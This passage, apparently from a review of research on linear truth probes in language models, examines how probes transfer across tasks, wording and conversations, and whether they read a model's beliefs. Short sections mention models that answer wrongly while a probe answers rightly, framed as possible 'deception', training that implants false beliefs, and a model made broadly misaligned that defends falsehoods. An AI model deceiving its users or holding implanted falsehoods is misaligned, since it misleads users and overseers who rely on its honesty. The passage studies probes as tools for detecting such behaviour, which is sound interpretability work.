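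The probe's advantage over asking the model directly was large for Mistral-7B but only about one point for Llama 2 13B Chat. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for many of the datasets, so a probe could have done well on new tasks by recognising GPT-4's style. This can't explain the results on text completion, where the wrong endings came with the datasets and the mass-mean probe on Llama 2 7B Chat scored between 59.5% and 73.1%.

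A forum study from 2024 reached a similarly hopeful result on Llama 2 13B Chat. Its author trained about 1,500 probes, using eight training methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, and tested each probe on every dataset. The datasets came from the papers on CCS, representation engineering and the geometry of truth. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the test dataset. The best probe, a mass-mean direction learned from a dataset about classifying encyclopaedia entries, recovered 92.8% on average.

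Recovered accuracy makes transfer look better than it is. If a directly trained probe scores 90% on a two-way choice, random guessing recovers 56% of that, and a transferred probe that recovers 80% is right 72% of the time, which is close to Liu and colleagues' figure. The datasets also clustered by source paper. Each paper had its own prompt format, which probably affected transfer.

### Probes that work for one kind of task

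Researchers who test probes on answers the models wrote themselves have been more sceptical. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B write free-form answers to questions from ten datasets, then trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct.

Probes worked well within a dataset, especially when applied to the answer tokens. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal is strongest at "Hartford" and weaker at the end of the sentence. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, moving the probe from the last token to the answer raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics.

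Orgad and colleagues found that most probes also scored above chance on other datasets, but rarely beat a baseline that needs no training, the lowest raw score the model gave to any token of its answer. The exceptions were mostly transfers between tasks that use similar skills, such as recalling facts about trivia and films, or using common sense to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth.

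Their scoring favored the probes. They picked the best layer and token for each test dataset, and they counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 in case a signal had reversed, so strict scoring doesn't explain the weak results. But a probe that only matches the baseline could still be detecting a general signal, so the comparison is better evidence about whether the probe is worth using than about whether a general direction exists.

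The labels also matter, because when a model is confidently wrong, its activations may represent the answer as true even though the answer is labeled "incorrect". A probe trained on such labels has to predict errors, and the signs of an error may differ between tasks. The sign may be an unfamiliar name in trivia or a slip in an intermediate step in arithmetic. These results are therefore weaker evidence about how models represent the truth of a sentence they read.

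*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) measured the angles between probes. It used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Phi-4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, again with the models' own answers, on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between similar trivia datasets but mostly failed to transfer between dissimilar ones, such as biology and word problems. The cosine between two probes was usually below 0.5, but it was above 0.7 for the two closest datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

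"Orthogonal" means at right angles, which is a strong description of these numbers. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Even if the activations varied along only a hundred directions, the typical value would be about 0.1, so a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 would indicate real overlap. The angles also explained only 35% of the variation in how much accuracy the probes lost.

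Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh gave a stronger result. Scores fell substantially on every dataset, and a more complex probe, with 16 small networks and a component that chose between them, did no better. Azizian and colleagues also tried to keep the share of wrong answers that a probe accepts below 30% on an unfamiliar task. Their most cautious method accepted an average of 9% of the wrong answers, but only 24% of the correct ones.

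Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found even lower cosines between tasks in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They computed separate directions for ARC-Challenge (school science), the biology questions in MMLU, and TruthfulQA, using 50 multiple-choice questions for each. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the correct one, then averaged these differences to get the task's direction. No pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most were below 0.17.

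The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they used the science direction to choose answers elsewhere, compared with choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

| Test questions | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
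| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible next sentence) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, with its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

Armstrong and colleagues explain this pattern by the angles between directions, but their results don't fit that explanation well. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the science and biology directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.16. Yet the science direction raised accuracy on biology by 20.4 points, while the biology direction didn't raise it at all. MMLU has only 10 to 30 examples per subject for learning a direction, so the biology direction was probably mostly noise, and noise alone makes two estimates of the same direction look unrelated.

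TruthfulQA's isolation may also have a simpler cause. A direction learned from 50 of its questions may mostly measure negation and caution, which are common in its true answers but irrelevant to school science.

### Unfamiliar wording and longer conversations

Rewording a statement can weaken the signal even when the task stays the same. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements in ways that should not matter to someone who knows the facts. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and swapped the labels. They used ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's.

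Unlike in a normal transfer test, Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of the data. A low score therefore means that true and false statements were harder to tell apart in the activations, at least for the probes they tried, and not that a probe had learned the wrong thing on the original sentences.

On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Across all four datasets, a neural network probe had starting AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.98. Scores fell as the text became less familiar to the model, measured by perplexity. The slope ranged from −0.07 in Gemma 3 4B, almost no decline, to −1.53 in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model. Translation also lowered scores, even though it barely changed perplexity.

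Haller and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models' knowledge is shallow. A more modest reading is that a model may not recognise a fact in a garbled sentence, and so have nothing to represent as true or false. As this reading predicts, Llama 3.1 8B's answers when asked directly whether the altered statements were true worsened even more than the probes' results did (−0.64, against −0.43 for a linear probe). The result limits how useful probes can be on messy text, but it is not evidence for separate truth directions.

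Negation was the exception, hardly affecting a neural network probe trained on negated text. The activations contained the information needed to classify negated sentences, so SAPLMA's failure on them came from its training data.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, varied where the false statement appears. They put 5,202 true and false statements into short, prewritten conversations and tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and Ministral 8B Instruct. Probes trained on plain statements carried over well to conversations that ended with the assistant's true or false claim. The probes failed when a little small talk followed the claim, and training them on the short conversations didn't help.

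The probe reads the last token, which may mostly reflect small talk if the conversation ends with it. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens therefore ended every conversation with the same sentence, asking the model to consider whether the conversation contained truths or lies. This largely restored the transfer from short to long conversations. A closing sentence about counting letters also helped, though less, so part of the problem was that the conversations had ended differently. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens also centred the activations separately for each format and topic, which a detector couldn't do with a single new conversation.

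### Why a failed transfer does not rule out a general direction

A small example with invented numbers shows how a probe can miss a general truth direction. Suppose every activation contains a general feature that is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, whatever the subject. Each subject also has its own feature. The geography feature is +2 for true geography statements and −2 for false ones, but in statements about other subjects it is randomly +1 or −1, regardless of truth. The other subjects' features work the same way.

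A mass-mean probe trained on geography gives the general reading a weight of 1 and the geography feature a weight of 2. It classifies every geography sentence correctly. For a true history sentence, the general reading is 1 but the geography feature is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the total is either 1 + 2 = 3 or 1 − 2 = −1 and the probe does no better than guessing. The probe fails even though it uses the general reading, because the geography feature has the larger weight.

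A second model could have the subject features but no general reading. A probe trained on its geography sentences would also score 50% on history. The transfer test gives the same result for both models, even though they differ on the point that researchers disagree about.

Training on more subjects can help a probe carry over to a new one. When a probe is trained on equal amounts of data from n subjects, the weight on the general reading stays at 1, but the weight on each subject's feature shrinks to 2/n, because that feature follows truth in only one of the n subjects. The table gives the probe's accuracy on a subject that was not in its training data.

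| Training subjects | Model with a general reading | Model without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | about 95% | 50% |

A probe can work on every subject it was trained on even if its direction isn't a general truth direction. In the second model, for example, a probe can add the geography and history features together. For a true sentence from either subject, the sum is 2 + 1 or 2 − 1, which is always positive, so the probe classifies both subjects perfectly, although it only combines two narrow truth directions.

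A probe trained on all subjects together can pick any direction in the layer. If it had enough data and still failed on subjects where separate probes succeed, then no single direction in that layer would work for all of them. To show that a direction is general, researchers would have to train on many kinds of task and test on kinds that were absent from training. They could also shift activations along the direction and check whether the model's judgements change in subjects that weren't used to find it. Marks and Tegmark did this when they used directions from city sentences to change the model's judgements about translations.

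The sceptical results are weaker than they look. When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven datasets, it did only slightly worse than seven separate probes, whereas a clear failure would have counted against a single direction. They point out that the sum of the separate probes works about as well, which is consistent with the single probe combining several narrow directions. Their poor results on a seventh dataset after training on six could mean that there is no general direction, or that six datasets were too few to isolate it. Liu and colleagues' test on unseen tasks is better because it used 41 training datasets, and accuracy rose as the training data became more varied. Scores of 70% to 77% suggest that something general exists, but that it is far from a complete guide to truth.

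### Broad and narrow directions side by side

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a single model has truth directions ranging from ones that work across nearly all subjects to ones that work for only one.

The main tests used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and five types of statement: true by definition, true as a matter of fact, true by logic, true within a work of fiction, and ethically right. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others. They did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two sets designed to separate truth from what a user expects. In the first set, the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the second, the user has asked for dishonest statements, so a true statement counts as a lie. A probe trained on the second set scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, which means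 it usually ranked false statements above true ones. A probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each set as a probe trained on that set alone.

Ying and colleagues take the success of the combined probe as proof that a general direction exists and that the other probes failed to find it. Azizian and colleagues had already obtained much the same result but concluded the opposite. The combined probe was tested on new examples of the types it was trained on, so it could be a sum of narrow directions.

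The evidence for narrow directions is stronger. Ying and colleagues found a direction that worked across all the types of truth, removed it from the activations, trained again, and repeated this until they had several shared directions at right angles to each other. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logic to 100% on a test about insider trading. After removing the shared directions, they trained a probe on each type separately, and these probes were still accurate on their own type but close to chance on the others. In another experiment, they erased everything that linear probes could use to judge one type of truth. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own material, but they now carried over to some types and not to others.

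The researchers also explain why ordinary angles predict transfer so poorly. Activations in their model have 8,192 numbers but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can point in quite different directions along which the activations hardly vary, and this makes no difference to their verdicts. Their remedy weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

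Here a and b are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, with a variance of 1 along the first and 0.0001 along the second, and the probes are (1, 5) and (1, −5). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 25) / 26, or −0.92, which makes the probes look nearly opposite. The weighted version is (1 − 0.0025) / (1 + 0.0025), or 0.995, so the probes would give almost identical results.

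In Ying and colleagues' data, the ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in how well probes carried over, and the weighted cosine explained 98%. The higher figure is less surprising than it sounds, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect on that data, another whose scores correlate strongly with it must also do well. The weighted cosine helps show that a low ordinary cosine does not imply separate notions of truth, but it can't be used to predict transfer to a new subject because it requires a probe already trained on that subject.

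The case for a general direction is weakest in steering experiments. Ying and colleagues shifted activations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions and measured how much the model preferred the correct answer to a wrong one of the same type. Narrow directions raised the log of the probability ratio by 0.05 on average, or about 5% in the ratio itself, while the general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07. The effects are small, and the questions covered only factual recall, which favoured narrow directions learned from facts. But the researchers suggest that the general direction may be a combination of narrow ones, and that only the narrow ones influence what the model writes. If so, the general direction would be useful for monitoring a model but would not be a single representation of truth that the model uses.

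Training a model to be an assistant also moves these directions. In the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on four of the truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on the answers changed to please a user, compared with 0.62 in the chat version.

### Layer, difficulty and instructions

Whether a probe carries over also depends on which layer's activations it uses. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences about cities and tested them on negated ones. In early layers, the probes labeled true negated sentences false and false ones true, but in the middle layers they did not. A researcher could therefore report a complete failure of transfer after studying only layer 7, or a success after studying only a middle layer.

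The truth signal also becomes usable at different layers for different tasks. Probes for simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts were almost perfect by the early to middle layers, but the signal for arithmetic and counting appeared much later. When tasks are compared at a single layer, the model may therefore have finished the computation for one task but not for another.

Poulis and colleagues trained a probe only on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52". At layer 25, it had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about which country a city is in. The equations and the city statements share no vocabulary or subject, so this is good evidence that the probe found something general.

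Probes transferred poorly to harder versions of the same tasks. A statement such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" can be checked by looking up two facts, but with five cities the model has to keep count. A probe trained on the two-city version scored 0.57 on the five-city version, while a probe trained on the five-city version scored 0.82, so there was a signal that the first probe missed. Equations seem to pose a different problem. When the prompt asked whether an equation with three operations was correct, even a probe trained on such equations scored only 0.59, perhaps because the model had not worked out the answer by the end of the text.

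Asking the model to judge a statement also changed the direction that probes found. Poulis and colleagues presented each statement either on its own or after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the probes trained on the two versions were almost perpendicular. Probes trained with differently worded questions agreed closely with each other, so whether a question was asked mattered more than its wording. With such a question in the prompt, probes trained on one-step equations classified the simple city statements perfectly. Some of the apparent disagreement between studies may come from whether the researchers asked the model to judge the statements.

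The study covers four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain some of the decline.

### One subject, several changes

Most transfer tests change the topic, wording and source of the questions at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, separated these changes within medicine. They trained linear probes on four Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 400 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.775 on held-out questions in the same style.

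| What changed | Test data | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Medical specialty | MedQA questions from eight specialties that were not in the training data | 0.03 |
| Style of writing | Held-out MedQA questions rewritten as a patient's question, a clinical note or casual chat | 0.10 |
| Source | Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Source | MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams | 0.21 |

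Mishra and colleagues call the truth direction "largely robust" to style, but the probe's starting AUROC of 0.775 was only 0.275 above guessing. Changing the style removed about a third of that margin, and moving to MedMCQA removed about three quarters. Clinical notes, with their fragments and abbreviations, were the hardest style for every model. Adding all four styles to the training data recovered 0.06 of the lost AUROC.

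An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the restyled questions, so the researchers also tested the probes on 84 questions that members of the public had posted online. The probes scored 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.68 on Llama 3 8B, but only 0.61 and 0.54 on the two smaller Gemma models. Style therefore seems to matter less in more capable models, although these questions also differed from the exam in other ways.

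The failure on MedMCQA is harder to explain. Probes trained on MedMCQA did almost as badly on MedQA, with an AUROC of 0.607. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA barely changed the AUROC (0.561 before, 0.559 after). The drop was also larger than the effects of style and specialty added together. Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how the exam's authors wrote the wrong answers, but they inferred this by elimination and did not test it. The models may also know fewer of MedMCQA's answers, in which case part of the drop comes from missing knowledge rather than a direction that failed to transfer.

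Negation caused trouble here as well. Mishra and colleagues found that the probes' most confident errors included a pattern of rejecting correct sentences that contained an explicit negation. They did not measure how much this lowered accuracy, but they suggest testing whether Bürger and colleagues' separate polarity direction would fix it.

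## Does a truth probe read what the model believes?

A truth probe detects something that tracks the truth of simple statements, but experiments have not yet established that this is the model's belief. In June 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann gave conceptual reasons for doubt that would apply even to a probe that handled negated statements perfectly. Researchers have since proposed criteria for belief, which current models and probes only partly meet.

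### The argument from labels

Levinstein and Herrmann's main argument has three premises:

1. Researchers who train a probe with labels need statements that the model is in a position to know and that people can label without dispute.
2. On such statements, truth coincides with other properties. "Paris is in France" is true, but it is also widely believed, found in textbooks and easy to verify.
3. Training rewards a probe only for matching the labels, so it does not favour truth over any other property that produces the same labels.

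A high score on such statements therefore can't show which property the probe detects. This matters because people want to use probes beyond similar statements, to learn what a model represents about open questions. Levinstein and Herrmann's examples include whether a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment and whether Caesar invaded Gaul out of ambition. Nobody can label these with enough confidence to add them to a training set.

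Faulty labels make it harder to tell whether a probe detects truth or textbook claims. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset includes the claim that humans have five senses, which is the textbook answer but not clearly true. If it is labeled "true", a probe that detects textbook claims would match the label, but a probe that detects truth might not.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in texts where a model follows instructions. If a probe is trained only on cases where the true answer is also the prescribed one, it can't distinguish the two. It may then fail on other cases even though a linear probe could still recover the truth from the activations.

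### Statements on which the properties differ

One response is to test probes on statements where truth differs from the other properties a probe might detect. For example, the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon is false but widely believed. The table shows how four ideal probes, each detecting a different property, would label this claim and three others.

| Statement | True | Widely believed | True and widely believed | True and verifiable |
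|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No | No | No |
| The Great Wall is visible from the Moon | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mâcon is in France | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Most training sets consist of statements like the first two, which don't distinguish the probes. The statement about the Great Wall separates truth from widespread belief, but a probe for "true and widely believed" still gets it right. That probe gets the statement about Mâcon wrong, because most people have no opinion about the town. No labelled statement can distinguish the last probe from a truth probe, because that would take a true statement that nobody can verify, and nobody could label it.

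Better data can therefore eliminate some rival explanations but not all, as Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge. Marks and Tegmark reply by limiting their claim. By "truth" they mean the truth or falsehood of a factual statement, which excludes correct answers to questions, insincere opinions such as "I like that plan", and false statements made on request. Their negated statements rule out probable wording as the explanation. But they concede that their data can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements.

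Misconceptions are the obvious next test, but in TruthfulQA, the best-known collection, the true and false answers also differ in wording. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used outdated beliefs instead. For each of 15 historical characters, a language model wrote 120 claims that are now known to be false but that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. It also wrote 120 false claims that the character would have rejected, on matching topics.

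The researchers used probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The score of the outdated beliefs rose only from about 0.38 to 0.43 after Llama 3.3 70B had learned to play the characters. The starting score was already well above that of ordinary falsehoods, perhaps partly because the probe responds to plausibility. Past acceptance of these beliefs is unlikely to be the reason, since claims that the characters would have rejected scored about the same.

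Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate the accepted claims from the rejected ones. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). This is evidence that the truth probe doesn't track "believed by person X", one of the rival properties on Levinstein and Herrmann's list, at least when X is long dead. The truth probe could still track "widely believed today", since few people now believe in the aether.

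### Labels describe the world, not the model

A model can also represent a false statement as true. A perfect belief probe should then label the statement true, but researchers would count that as an error. Training a probe for accuracy therefore trains it to disagree with the model's beliefs wherever those are mistaken. A model may also have no belief about a statement if it never encountered the subject in training. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, use the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false whether or not the model has encountered Bissau.

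Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and they check this by sampling five answers per question. They discard questions the model gets wrong because they want to test whether probes can recover knowledge the model has. On the remaining questions, the default belief is always true, so the data can't show whether a probe follows the belief or the truth.

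### What a probe's probability measures

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. As *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four. A probe also outputs a number between 0 and 1, which can look like the model's credence.

Levinstein and Herrmann's second argument is that a probe's output is the probe's own estimate, not the model's. Training adjusts only the probe, so it learns whatever function of the model's activations best predicts the labels. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts stock prices well by reversing every tip from an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's views, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys stocks.

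The probability a probe gives can also depend on how the probe was trained. Suppose a probe's weighted sum for "Paris is in France" is 2, which the sigmoid converts to 0.88. Doubling all its weights and its constant raises the sum to 4 and the probability to 0.98, even though the model and every label stay the same. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add that a score of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the model may be uncertain or the probe may be poor at separating such statements.

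CCS has this problem by design, because its confidence loss rewards extreme outputs. A probe that gives 0.6 to a statement and 0.4 to its negation can cut its loss from 0.16 to 0.0001 by giving 0.99 and 0.01 instead, no matter how unsure the model is. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that CCS could at best reveal which statements a model accepts.

They also suggest a way to train probes on uncertain statements. A prompt could describe someone drawing a ball at random from an urn with six yellow and four purple balls. The statement "The ball drawn is purple" would then have the label 0.4. Researchers would have a correct probability to train on, though it would still be the probe that learned to output it.

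### Why coherence does not single out truth

CCS looks for a property that a sentence has whenever its negation lacks it. Levinstein and Herrmann's third argument is that truth is not the only such property. For any property P, the probability that a sentence "is true and has P" and the probability that it "is false or lacks P" add up to 1, because the second claim denies the first. P could be "widely believed", for example, so the laws of probability alone can't identify truth.

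The argument is weaker against this P than it looks, because CCS pairs a sentence with its own negation, not with the denial that the sentence is "true and widely believed". If most people accept the myth about the Great Wall, a probe for "true and widely believed" would give 0 to "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon", which is false, and also 0 to "The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon", which is true but not widely believed. Because the outputs sum to 0 instead of 1, the consistency loss is 1, so pairs like this would show that the probe doesn't track truth alone.

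A probe for "widely believed" would pass the test, with outputs of 1 and 0. So would a probe for the opinions of any person whose views are consistent, or for the facts of a fictional world. Testing more kinds of sentence would expose contradictions, but it could not show which consistent set of claims the probe tracks.

### Why a text predictor might track truth

None of this implies that models lack beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reject that conclusion, which they attribute to Murray Shanahan and to Emily Bender and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots". On this view, a language model only predicts which words follow others, so nothing inside it can be sensitive to truth.

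Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the view confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs accurate beliefs about companies. Similarly, distinguishing true from false may help a model predict text. Ravfogel and colleagues later showed this in a toy model, where separating true from false statements improved predictions. Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that accurate beliefs are always useful. They cite evolutionary models in which forming them isn't advantageous, and conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

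The same reasoning gives some support to the rival properties. People write what they believe, so a model that predicts their text also benefits from representing what is widely believed and what a particular kind of author believes. A model could represent all of these along with truth.

### When the probe and the model disagree

If probes read beliefs, a model that gives a wrong answer while its probe gives the right one would seem to be hiding something. Zou and colleagues had interpreted such gaps as dishonesty. In *Cognitive Dissonance* (late 2023), Liu and colleagues examined how these disagreements arise in GPT2-XL and GPT-J.

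They turned three datasets into questions with two possible answers. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions from web searches, SciQ contains science exam questions, and CREAK contains true and false claims written by crowd workers. The model's own answer was the option to which it gave the higher probability. The probe was linear and used the last layer's activation after the question and a candidate answer. The researchers also averaged the two methods' probabilities:

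p = λ · p_probe + (1 − λ) · p_model

They chose the weight λ using 500 separate examples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Model | Own answer | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
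| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe was more accurate than the models' own answers in every comparison, by about a point on BoolQ and by 12 to 21 points on CREAK. On CREAK the models' answers were close to chance accuracy, perhaps partly because of the prompt.

Liu and colleagues then sorted the questions by the probability each method gave to the correct answer. They counted a method as confidently wrong on a question if that probability was below one third, confidently right if it was above two thirds, and uncertain if it was in between.

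| | Model confidently wrong | Model uncertain | Model confidently right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe confidently right** | "Deception" | Heterogeneity | Agreement |
| **Probe uncertain** | Confabulation | Agreement | Heterogeneity |
| **Probe confidently wrong** | Agreement | Probe confabulation | Probe error |

In confabulation, the model is confident in a wrong answer while the probe is uncertain. In heterogeneity, the two methods do well on different questions. Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks because they regard this kind of disagreement as necessary but not sufficient for deception. "Deception" cases were rare outside CREAK, and on BoolQ and SciQ the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

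Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, but GPT-J's own answers were poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK. Suppose GPT-J answers 100 questions with high confidence but gets only 40 right, while a probe answers each with confidence barely above 50% and gets 55 right. The probe is 15 points more accurate without being confident about any answer, so its lead isn't evidence that the model has a belief it doesn't express.

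The probe had also learned from many labelled examples, while the model had none. To make the comparison fairer, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs. The fine-tuned model beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. The researchers caution that the relation between internal representations and output may be more complex in future models.

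### Four standards for a belief representation

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose what a probe would have to find to be reading a model's beliefs. They first explain why the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on models. Economists can pay people in a way that rewards honest forecasts. Under one such scheme, a person who reports a probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects 79 cents for reporting 0.7 but only 70 cents for reporting 1. A model can't receive the money and may not care about it. But its activations are fully open to inspection, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs there.

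| Standard | What it requires | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer | Other properties coincide with truth on such questions |
| Coherence | The beliefs are consistent across negation, rewording and combinations with "and" or "or" | Any consistent point of view passes |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across subjects | It shows that a signal is general, but not what the signal is |
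| Use | The model relies on the representation as it would on a belief when choosing its output | Researchers don't know the model's goals, so they can't always say what proper use would look like |

The more fully a representation meets each standard, the more useful it is to call it a belief. Accuracy is included because true beliefs should help explain why models perform well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, since a model trained on misleading text could reasonably believe falsehoods, but reasonableness is much harder to test. Uniformity is a practical requirement. A model might track truth differently for each subject, but then people couldn't decode its beliefs about a new subject.

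To illustrate what it means for a model to use a representation, they imagine shifting the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and then asking the model what to take when going out in the rain. If the model stops recommending an umbrella, it was probably relying on that representation. Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments are a simpler version of this test, because they changed only how the model labelled statements.

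A probe could meet all four standards and still read something other than belief. For example, a representation of "accepted by scientists" would be accurate, largely coherent and uniform, and a model could rely on it when answering. A model that used it for everything would be hard to distinguish from one that believed what scientists accept, so the difference may not matter for many purposes. It would matter if the model had evidence against the accepted view.

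### Tests of coherence, uniformity and use

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested the coherence of three probing methods on four models by placing other sentences before a statement. The probes' outputs shifted appropriately when the context supported or contradicted the statement, but irrelevant context also shifted them considerably. Moving a premise's representation along the probe's direction partly moved the representations of related statements too, which is some evidence that the model uses that direction.

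Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on criteria taken partly from Herrmann and Levinstein. They added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model should represent as neither true nor false. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently labelled these true or false. The researchers' own probe, which has a separate direction for each of the three classes, transferred better to new subjects. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. The direction for the third class may partly reflect unfamiliar names, since all the examples of that class contain them.

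They test for use by shifting the activation just before the answer and measuring whether the probability of the correct ending changes more than that of a random one. On a standardised scale, the effect was 0.44 for their probe and 0.16 for the mass-mean probe. TTPD, which was designed to separate truth from polarity, reached 0.41 but transferred poorly, so a direction can influence a model's output without being uniform.

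One way to separate truth from a model's beliefs is to train the model on documents that assert a falsehood. A probe that reads beliefs should then start to label the falsehood true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) uses truth probes on models trained this way to measure how deeply they accept the implanted facts. After the training, the probes strongly favored the falsehood on multiple-choice questions and moderately favored it on chat transcripts. But on chats they also favored it in the original model, so they may not work well on that format. The method also can't rule out that the probes read what the model represents as widely believed, because documents that repeat a falsehood could lead the model to represent it as common opinion.

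Sturgeon and colleagues compared probe readings with behaviour. They had the model assert a false claim, then challenged it to see whether it would stand by the claim.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score for false claims | False claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of a historical character's speech | 0.05 | 14% |
| More intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Harmful advice that made the model broadly misaligned | 0.28 | 56% |

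The rise in probe score in the last row is for claims about historical atrocities, while the share defended is for all the kinds of false claim tested. The last two models defended falsehoods about equally often, but the probe score rose more than twice as much in one as in the other. Within the first model, probe scores weakly predicted which claims it would defend (a correlation of 0.21). Fine-tuning had rotated the truth direction in the last two models, so the researchers had to train new probes for them.

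Whether the probe or the behaviour should count as showing what a model believes depends on the theory of belief. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that philosophers have not agreed on one. Representationalists identify a belief with an internal representation, and dispositionalists define it by how it corresponds to behaviour.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, take the behavioural route and use no probes. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 different questions, including requests for a probability, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then tested whether a single number z, the inferred degree of belief, could predict the answers. For decisions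 with a stated threshold τ, the model is

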